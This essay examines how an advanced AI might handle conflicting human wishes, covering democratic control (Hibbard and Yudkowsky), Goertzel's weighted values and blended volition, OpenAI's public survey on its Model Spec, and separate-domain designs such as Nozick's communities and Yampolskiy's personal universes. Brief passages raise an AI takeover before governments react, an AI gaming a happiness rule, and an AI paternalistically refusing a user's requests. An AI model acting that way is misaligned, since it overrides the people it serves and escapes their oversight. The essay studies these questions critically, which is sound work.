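Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted people to have a say before anyone built the AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the Singularity Institute's guidelines for designing a friendly AI ignored politics. He argued that, whatever individual researchers wanted, corporations would build AIs to make profits and governments would build them to gain military and political power. He thought only a strong public movement acting through elected governments could force these organisations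 to protect everyone's interests.

Yudkowsky answered the next day that "there is nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a set of values could give it values that fairly represented the human species, leaving no conflict of interest to settle by voting. Without that knowledge, they would destroy the world by accident, so people struggling over whose values to use were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also thought that his own time would later look barbaric, as the twentieth century already did, so it would be unfair for one civilisation to impose its morality on the next billion years. But he allowed that if AI turned out to be a technology that officials could understand, and that did not rapidly improve itself, the argument might be ordinary politics.

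Hibbard pointed out that officials already regulated nuclear power, and that Americans had used the democratic process to stop building new plants because they doubted the plants were safe.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would make a good outcome more likely. Hibbard drafted a rule that any machine that could learn and that ran faster than some limit, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have to start with human happiness as its only reward, recognised from people's faces, voices and body language. The government could run a single project, as it did to build the atomic bomb, or license private projects and put inspectors on their design teams. Hibbard expected professionals to improve the draft. He cared more about "the consent of the governed", because he thought that people resist changes that others force on them, and that anyone who respects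 humanity enough to want it safe should also ask for its agreement.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI could satisfy this regulation with a euphoric drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. He said the regulation would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people. In the same message, he wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins had already written to the list that most Americans believed in demons and couldn't find Iraq on a map. Hibbard saw contempt for ordinary people in these messages, and they reminded him of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

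Yudkowsky had good reason to distrust the draft regulation. A machine that learns to produce smiles may produce them in ways that nobody wants, and no vote can change that. But voters can have a say in an AI without designing it. They could decide whether anyone may build one, who inspects it and how long to wait, just as people who couldn't design a reactor could stop new ones from being built.

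A year after this exchange, Yudkowsky proposed basing the future on what the same public would decide if it were wiser. That isn't inconsistent, but it means that a CEV doesn't have the authority of a democratic vote, since it is meant to depart from the votes people would actually cast.

Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether Yudkowsky's institute meant to build an AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it could enforce its design without those governments. This is a serious problem for any claim that humanity chose a CEV, because somebody has to decide to switch the AI on before it has predicted anything, and that decision can't rest on its predictions.

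Hibbard also wanted people to keep interacting with the AI once it was running. In his 2005 critique, he contrasted this with working out a "final" volition in advance, and objected that history has no final state. That is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who expected humanity to replace the procedure and hoped that people would keep growing up. In Hibbard's design, people would influence the AI mainly by being happy or unhappy. The AI would combine everyone's happiness, giving extra weight to unhappiness and to the future. If it treated Ruth by force and she looked miserable, it would learn from her face, but it might still calculate that fifty contented years would make up for a bad month. Because the AI would respond to her mood and not to her refusal, elected governments would have to protect her.

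### Choice as one value among three

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building his own general-purpose AI, gave choice a more direct role. Three months before the CEV paper, his *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) proposed that advanced AI should maximise happiness, growth and choice, a principle he called *Voluntary Joyous Growth*.

He started with happiness, but an AI that maximised only that might replace everything with a single wave of pleasure. So he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. An AI with only those two aims would probably still get rid of humans, because they are far from maximally happy and use matter that it could put to better use. He then added choice so that people could remain human, and even stay unhappy, if they wanted to.

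Goertzel's scheme weighs choice against happiness and growth, so choice is not an absolute right, and he gave no exact weights. Suppose that treating Ruth by force would add 5 points of happiness and 2 of growth but remove 6 points of choice. If the three values count equally, the total rises by 1 and the AI treats her. If choice counts double, the total falls by 5 and the AI leaves her alone. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much her refusal counts.

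Her wish counts for even less if somebody opposes it. When two beings' wills conflict, Goertzel's AI favours the choice that leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. If her neighbour wants her to have the treatment and it would make her happier, his wish could prevail over hers.

Goertzel considered a version in which choice came first and the other values only settled conflicts. He preferred the weighted version because, if choice came first, free minds might all retire into private video games and refuse happiness and growth forever. That would be a sad use of freedom, but nobody else has grounds to object, because the choices in his example don't conflict.

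He also said openly that he would trust the public only so far. Most people believe in God and think this a good part of human nature, but he thought the belief did great harm and felt obliged to keep it out of any AI he helped create. He acknowledged that this might seem "bizarrely egomaniacal", but pointed out that most people once thought slavery was ethical, and he doubted that any existing political institution could lead humanity out of its delusions.

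### A blend that people make for themselves

Goertzel later preferred a method in which people do much of the work that Yudkowsky gave to the AI. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, call the result *coherent blended volition*. It grew out of Goertzel's earlier idea of looking for a compact, consistent set of values close to those humanity already holds. CEV would leave out Fred's plan to kill Steve because Fred would disown it, whereas Goertzel's earlier method would leave it out because few other people want it and it doesn't fit humanity's other values.

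People with opposed preferences can sometimes agree on a blend even when no average exists. For example, if half of a country wants one official language and half wants another, they might agree to run schools in both. Each side has to agree that the blend contains enough of what matters most to it. This is modeled on a method that helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, which Adam Kahane and Peter Senge describe in *Solving Tough Problems*. People with opposed views work through possible futures together in detail. They come to understand one another and sometimes find solutions that neither side would have thought of alone.

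This process may involve much of the same correction as CEV, but people actually learn facts and reconsider their views instead of having software predict how they would. Someone who changes her mind in such a meeting knows why she did, and she can still refuse the result. Goertzel and Pitt also think building the technology for such discussions would be much easier than building software to extrapolate what humanity would want.

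A few dozen people can spend a week exploring the future of South Africa, but eight billion can't do the same for the future of the world. Goertzel and Pitt concede that few people have the time or the wish to take part in every decision. They suggest that an AI could make routine decisions from profiles of people's beliefs, as long as anyone could step in directly on a contentious issue. If people strongly disagreed, the AI would set up a deeper discussion.

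That brings prediction back, with a way for people to override it. The override is valuable, but it works only if people hear about a decision in time and can get the AI to treat it as contentious. If hardly anyone but Ruth objects to treating people like her, the AI may class the matter as routine. Even if she did step in, she would be joining a discussion about what everyone should do. She could decide about her own treatment only if that discussion ended in a rule that left the decision to her.

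Goertzel and Pitt also doubt that governments can provide the control Hibbard wanted. They expect some countries to keep developing advanced AI if others ban it, and they think officials would struggle to tell dangerous research from ordinary software. But people who have agreed on a blend still need a way to make the builders of an AI use it, which was the point of Hibbard's question to Yudkowsky.

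### Asking the public how an AI should behave

AI companies have begun to ask the public about much smaller decisions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each saw five to twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

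The participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system separately looked for changes to the Spec to bring it closer to what people seemed to want. A model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported the researcher's proposals.

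OpenAI asked people about particular answers and inferred which general rules they would support. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants. It acknowledged that it might have misread them, and that only asking them directly would settle whether they wanted a proposed rule. This is a small case of treating a predicted choice as an actual one, and it is easy to correct because the participants were real people who could have answered another question.

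The company then adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. The more fundamental a rule was, the less likely public input was to change it. The company had some good reason for this, since participants had judged one conversation at a time and had not necessarily considered whether a permissive rule might help someone manipulate millions of voters. But it means that participants were giving advice. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* presents such projects as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. A survey of a thousand people, with the company making the final decision, may well improve the rules, but it gives humanity very little control over them.

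In 2007, New Zealand's police gave people a more direct part in wording a law. Goertzel and Pitt recount that the police put a proposed new policing law on a website and invited the public to help draft it before presenting a draft to parliament. Participants had no vote on whether the law passed, though they could vote against the politicians who had one.

Neither project gave anyone more authority over their own life. A participant in OpenAI's survey had a small influence on how its models treat everybody by default. A separate feature, personalisation, lets users change how a model behaves towards them within the company's safety limits. For example, someone who prefers blunt answers can ask for them without convincing other people that bluntness is best.

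OpenAI concentrated on preferences that survey participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, so people with unusual views, whom the common default suited least, had the least effect on it. The company has suggested that it might one day offer several defaults, each reflecting different values.

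## Would giving each person a separate domain solve the conflict?

A superintelligence could offer people a choice of societies. People who can't agree on how to live could each have a place to live in their own way, and they would have much less to vote on. Ruth could refuse her treatment in a domain where nobody else has a say.

Her case is easy because her refusal takes so little from anyone else, but a family's case is harder. Suppose Nadia wants to live in a farming village with one religion and no computers. Her husband, Oscar, wants to upload his mind and live in digital cities among millions of strangers. Their daughter, Lena, is six. Victor, who lives next door, wants to use his computers to create a thousand new people. None of the adults wishes anyone harm.

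### Communities that anyone may leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) worked out a version of this idea for human communities. He began with a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world and live in it with whomever you like, but everyone you put there can also imagine a world and move to it. If Oscar imagines a city where he is king and everyone serves him, his subjects can imagine the same city without a king and move there. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine a better one whose other inhabitants would also want to stay.

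In real life, moving is expensive, people know little about other places, and some communities attack their neighbours. Nozick therefore wanted a minimal state to prevent such attacks and protect everyone's right to leave. Within those limits, a community could make almost any rules its members accepted. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that some communities would be highly illiberal. Nadia's village could ban computers, novels and divorce, as long as anyone who objected could leave.

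Nozick thought people differ too much for one society to suit them all. He added that even if one ideal pattern for society existed, people would be unlikely to find it by planning (quoted in Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023). He expected people to try many communities and abandon the bad ones. An AI that could predict how each community would turn out might save them much of this trial and error, but it wouldn't make Nadia and Oscar want the same life.

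The political theorist Chandran Kukathas doubted that a minimal state could protect separate communities and the right to leave them. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he argued that the state would have to collect taxes, which might ruin communities that produce little surplus. He also thought that protecting the right to leave would draw the state into deciding what that right involves. A superintelligence could probably guard Nadia's village without taxing it, but it would still have to decide whether the village must pay her for her land when she leaves or only let her go.

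### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a simulated universe that an AI continually adjusts to fit that person's own extrapolated volition. He divides the problem of aligning an AI with humanity into learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks it may be impossible to combine the values without sacrificing somebody's interests, so his proposal skips that step.

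Oscar could choose to be an emperor or a slave in his universe. Its other inhabitants could be characters with no inner life, so he could behave as badly as he liked without hurting anyone. An undo button would reverse anything he regretted. He could upload himself or keep his body and let robots look after it. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if people forgot they were in a simulation.

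People would share only the physical world that runs the simulations. A superintelligence would act as its "operating system" and allocate resources, much as the Sysop would have done. If this AI failed, everyone could be harmed, whereas a failure of the AI in charge of Oscar's universe would do damage only inside that universe. Yampolskiy lists the shared AI among his concerns and leaves the security of the machinery for future work.

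Yampolskiy also assumes that somebody has solved the problem of learning what each person wants. In case an early system gets it wrong, he suggests that users may have to state their wishes in precise language, and he quotes the defunct Open-Source Wish Project's attempt at a safe wish for immortality. The wish specifies how fast wounds heal and lets the wisher die by saying "I wish to be dead" five times without interruption. Ruth might want that clause, but Yampolskiy calls the wish far from foolproof. A private universe would spare Ruth from compromising with other people, but her wishes would be just as hard to interpret.

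Yampolskiy claims that his scheme is strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's wishes to be less well satisfied. Nadia is a counterexample, because she wants her husband Oscar to be happy but also wants him at the breakfast table, and a convincing imitation with no inner life would not be him. Yampolskiy would let the couple share a universe, with a "divorce" option in case it went badly, but they would have to accept a common set of values, which means compromising about computers again.

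### Rules about boundaries

Nadia and Oscar could also stay in one world and rely on rules about what each may do to the other. In a series of posts that began in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that theories of rational choice lack a concept of *boundaries*, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. Roughly, a boundary separates a system from its surroundings so that the outside affects the inside only through the boundary. Rewiring Nadia's brain while she sleeps would bypass the eyes, ears and judgement through which persuasion reaches her.

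The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, applies a similar idea to ethics. He imagines kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips, and who fill their garages and gardens with boxes of them. Carlsmith thinks liberal neighbours should tolerate this as they tolerate stamp collecting, because the paperclips are the owners' business. He calls a wish to change what other people do in their own space a *meddling preference*, one kind of external preference.

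On Carlsmith's account, a person's domain consists of their body, home, property and private relationships, not a separate place. Ordinary laws, backed by force, protect it. Even at home, people may not torture a child or a digital mind, because the victim has boundaries too.

The boundaries between domains are hard to draw. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals own their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor people who love staples. A commenter on his essay gives the example of a tall building that blocks a neighbour's sunlight, and warns that an AI devoted to protecting boundaries would encourage people to describe everything they want as defending one. Nadia, for example, might complain that the hum of Victor's computers invades her village. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, suggests that people may be able to enforce boundaries only temporarily,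 since microscopic machines that ignore boundaries may be easier to build than machines that defend them.

### Background rules and steering one's own life

Yudkowsky worries instead that a person whose universe fits them perfectly may have nothing left to do. In *Free to Optimize*, he imagines an AI whose goal is for you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250 and leaves.

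Your decision to work made no difference to your total, even though you seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself. If the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million. Now suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do. You still earn $999,750, so you end up with $1,999,750. This AI has given you 4,000 times as much but interfered less, because every dollar you earn now adds to your total.

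| The AI's policy | If you do nothing | If you earn $999,750 |
|---|---|---|
| Tops up the predicted shortfall | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gives a flat sum | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

A universe that keeps adjusting to Oscar's wishes resembles the top-up. If he wants adventure, it will supply adventures he can survive. Yudkowsky thinks people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe they do, so a convincing illusion would not satisfy them. He also worries about help that people trust too much. Some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds never become capable adults, because they have too little reason to try.

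His answer is a world with better rules that don't bend for individuals. People learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying to it for exceptions. He compares this with courts that follow precedent even when a fresh decision might be better, so that people can predict the law and make plans. Modern law does badly by this standard, since nobody can know all of it. One commenter on the essay proposes that a person should be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

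Another commenter doubts that the improved rules could be so simple. A rule that nobody ages might work like a law of nature, but a rule against cruelty would need something intelligent to recognise cruelty, so people might be living under an alien mind even if they had agreed to call it physics.

*Amputation of Destiny*, also by Yudkowsky, argues that people can lose the main role in their own lives even when nobody coerces them. Its example is the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where people live for about four hundred years in comfort while superintelligent Minds do everything important. Yudkowsky compares them to the four children in the Narnia stories, who help a lion win a war that he could have won alone. He would prefer the Minds to stand aside while people make their own future.

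That preference would also bind people who don't share it. Oscar might like a Mind to plan his days, as rich people now employ assistants, and an AI that refused in order to protect his character would be treating him like a child. But if the AI answers Oscar's requests, everyone else will know that it could answer theirs, and Nadia's neighbours may find it hard to take a bad harvest seriously. Oscar could move somewhere with a helpful AI, so even the least intrusive background rules may need separate places with different amounts of help.

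In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and shuts down once nobody needs it. But he calls this only the thought of a human mind and says that, like his favourite rights, it must not be written into the AI's code. In his 2004 paper, he adds that such rules would be complicated to build.

| Design | What a person controls | What everyone shares | Who enforces the limits |
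|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | Which community to join or leave | A ban on aggression and a right to leave | A minimal state |
| Personal universes | A whole simulated world | The physical world and its computers | A superintelligence |
| Boundary rules | Body, home, property and private relationships | Everything else, and the lines between domains | Laws, backed by force |
| Background rules | Their own plans | A few stable, learnable rules | An AI that sets the rules and then withdraws |

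### The child

If Nadia and Oscar had no daughter, any of these designs would help them a great deal. She could join her village, he could upload himself, and neither would need the other's permission. The designs would also end most quarrels about diet, dress, worship, work and entertainment.

But Lena can't grow up in a village without computers and in a digital city at the same time. If she alternates months between them, she will bring home stories that Nadia's village was founded to keep out. She can't decide for herself, because at six she hardly understands the choice, and whoever raises her until she does will shape her answer.

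A right to leave does little for a child who has never heard of anywhere else. Natural Rights Libertarian describes parents in an isolated community who neglect their children's education, leaving them ignorant of other ways of life and unable to cope outside. Nozick thought children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but he admitted that a community might consider it important that they don't. If the AI requires the village to teach Lena about uploading, the village will no longer be the one Nadia wanted, but without any such requirement, Lena may be unable to use her right to leave.

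Yudkowsky mentions people whose philosophy might lead them to give even infants private universes. For a six-year-old, a private universe would be worse than a shared one, because a world that fitted itself to her wishes might keep her from growing up.

Rules about boundaries don't resolve the conflict either. Parents tell children what to eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated, often against their will. The commenter with the tall building observes that it is hard to distinguish these things from abuse by asking whether someone crossed the child's boundaries. People judge by how much harm is done, and they disagree bitterly about what counts as harm. Oscar thinks a childhood without science would harm Lena, and Nadia thinks the same of a childhood without God.

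An AI that can upload people could make two Lenas and give one to each parent. Yampolskiy suggests something like this for people who would enjoy it, with copies of a person from different times in their life living in separate universes. But Nadia would still love the daughter growing up in the digital city and worry about her soul. The AI would also have turned one child into two, each living without one of her parents, on the authority of two adults who disagreed about what was good for her.

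### The neighbour's new people

With enough skill, Victor could program his thousand people to be happy to stay with him, so they would never use their right to leave. Nozick's thought experiment had a rule against imagining such people. Nobody could describe a world whose inhabitants, by definition, most wanted to live there, because a would-be king could otherwise imagine subjects who loved serving him.

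A ban on torture wouldn't stop Victor from creating people who want what he chooses, because they would be cheerful. A limit on what he may make them want would have to apply inside his domain before they exist, when nobody there could object. It would also have to permit ordinary parenting, since parents try hard to raise children who share their values and like coming home.

Victor's project also affects people outside his domain. Mass-produced minds could swing a vote, and the commenter who raised the tall building example notes that they could also exploit a rule that protects boundaries. If the AI may not switch off or move any of Victor's thousand minds without their consent, they could block other people's access to an area.

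He might also create people far more intelligent than his neighbours. *Amputation of Destiny* calls the creation of a new kind of sentient mind "a huge and non-undoable act", and Yudkowsky suggests that people now alive might prefer to become more intelligent themselves, gradually, before deciding what sorts of minds to add. But a commenter on the essay points out that among six billion people, somebody would want to become superintelligent at once. The commenter found it an odd moral position to hold him back because others aren't ready for anyone that clever. Doing so would also intrude deeply on his private life, since he wants to change his own brain.

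A barrier between the domains would help only if Victor's creations stayed on his side and Nadia didn't mind knowing about them. If the creations discovered everything worth discovering, Oscar might feel that his own research had become a hobby, even if he never met them.

### Dividing the galaxies

Separate domains also need land, energy and computers. Carlsmith cites an estimate that roughly twenty billion galaxies are within reach, or about two and a half for each person alive. That is far more than the one valley Nadia needs, so arguing about shares might seem petty.

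Some aims have no natural limit, though. Carlsmith imagines paperclip lovers who work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, and who become more powerful than all other groups combined without breaking a law or cheating anyone. Other people keep gardens that are enormous by present standards, but most of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but also that it is very different from an invasion and does not justify the same use of force.

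People with different values can often do better by trading than by splitting everything evenly. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose Nadia's village and a group of Victor's friends must divide the Earth and a hundred distant galaxies. The villagers value the whole Earth at 100 points and the galaxies at nothing. Victor's friends value each galaxy at 1 point and the Earth at 10. If each group takes half of everything, the villagers get 50 points and Victor's friends get 55. If the villagers take the Earth and Victor's friends take the galaxies, each group gets 100 points without changing its values.

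The trade works because the villagers don't care what happens in the galaxies. Suppose instead that they think artificial people are an abomination, and that each galaxy full of them lowers the villagers' score by 1.5 points. An even split leaves the villagers with 50 − 75 = −25, and the trade with 100 − 150 = −50. They would refuse the trade and might try to prevent Victor's friends from settling any galaxies at all.

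Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Victor could threaten to create people whose existence the villagers would hate unless they pay him. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat threats as a serious danger to any future that depends on bargaining. A rule against threats would have to distinguish this blackmail from a case in which Victor actually wants to create the same people but would accept payment to stop.

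Wei Dai, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, also gives a reason to wait before dividing anything. Dai imagines that people discover which moral theory is right after millions of years of study, but by then they have given most of the universe to AIs with other values. They can't take it back, whereas if they had waited, they could still have given it away. Carlsmith replies that the same argument would justify programmers in keeping everything for themselves, a problem CEV already faced in deciding whom to include. Dai answers, in part, that small groups have a poor record of solving morality by themselves.

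Before anyone can trade, somebody has to decide who owns what. Nadia's village would have very different amounts to bargain with depending on whether equal shares went to each living person, each country or each religion.

### Wanting a world in common

Some people want company more than a domain of their own. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky imagines men and women retreating to artificial lovers designed to please them, with the men perhaps settling the east side of the galaxy and the women the west. The lovers have no inner life, so nobody is exploited. He still finds the prospect sad, because romance is one of the most complicated things people do, and much of the complication comes from loving somebody who wasn't designed for you.

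He would like humankind to stay together, at least for as far ahead as he can see. But he writes that he "can't quite manage to argue" that his wish should bind someone who doesn't share it.

Giving each person a separate domain settles this kind of dispute in favour of whoever wants to leave. If Oscar leaves, Nadia loses her husband, and no amount of land makes up for that. This is surely the right rule for a marriage, because the alternative is to keep him prisoner.

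Separate domains are less clearly right for a whole society. Suppose Nadia's village has three hundred people, a school, a choir and an autumn festival. When one family leaves for a private universe, few people notice. After two hundred people have left, the school has closed and the choir has no tenors. The people who left got what they wanted, and nobody has crossed Nadia's boundaries. She still has her house and her valley, but she and the others who wanted to stay together can no longer live the life they chose, because it depended on their neighbors choosing it too.

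The owner of a domain also controls what enters it. Oscar could ask his universe for surprises, but the AI would choose ones he would probably like. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky wondered whether a person who might one day have to answer to the majority would need to pay some attention to the course of humankind, "rather than holing up in a cave forever without fear". He thought that might not be such a bad thing. For someone whose neighbours would persecute her, however, being able to live apart from them without fear is the reason to want a domain.

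### Who writes the common rules?

Like the Sysop, all of these designs need some common rules before the first domain opens, including what parents owe a child and how easy it must be to leave. Nadia and Oscar can't each write their own, because each one's rules would determine what the other may do.

Nozick would deny that this makes the rules a collective decision. He thought people have rights whether or not anyone voted for those rights, and that a state protecting them is not choosing a way of life for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held in later work that a society may demand only an "ethics of respect", which consists of rights against interference.

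This list is short, but people disagree about what belongs on it and how to apply it. People who accept a right against interference can still disagree about whether a village school interferes with Lena by never mentioning computers, or whether Oscar does by telling her what her mother left out. Carlsmith defends liberal boundaries but concedes that they are not a fully neutral arbiter and that drawing them requires taking a position. As Yudkowsky told Rovner, an AI has to get its list of rights from people. Unless the programmers impose their own list, the separate domains therefore depend on a collective choice.

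It would still be a much smaller collective choice than one about how everyone should live. Once a population has agreed on a rule about leaving villages, it doesn't have to discuss Ruth's treatment, and she doesn't have to convince eight billion people that seventy years are enough. People also have some reason to vote carefully on a general rule, because they will live under it themselves. A devout majority that wants to inspect Oscar's city for sin, for example, would have to allow inspectors into its own villages.

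But even small rules can remove the freedom a domain seems to offer. If the common definition of neglect includes letting someone die of a treatable condition, Ruth's home is no longer a refuge, even though nobody voted against her specifically. The rules also need some way to change, and if Victor's thousand turn out to be people, they should presumably have a say in the next version. Whoever decides whether they are people therefore also decides whether they can vote on the rules.
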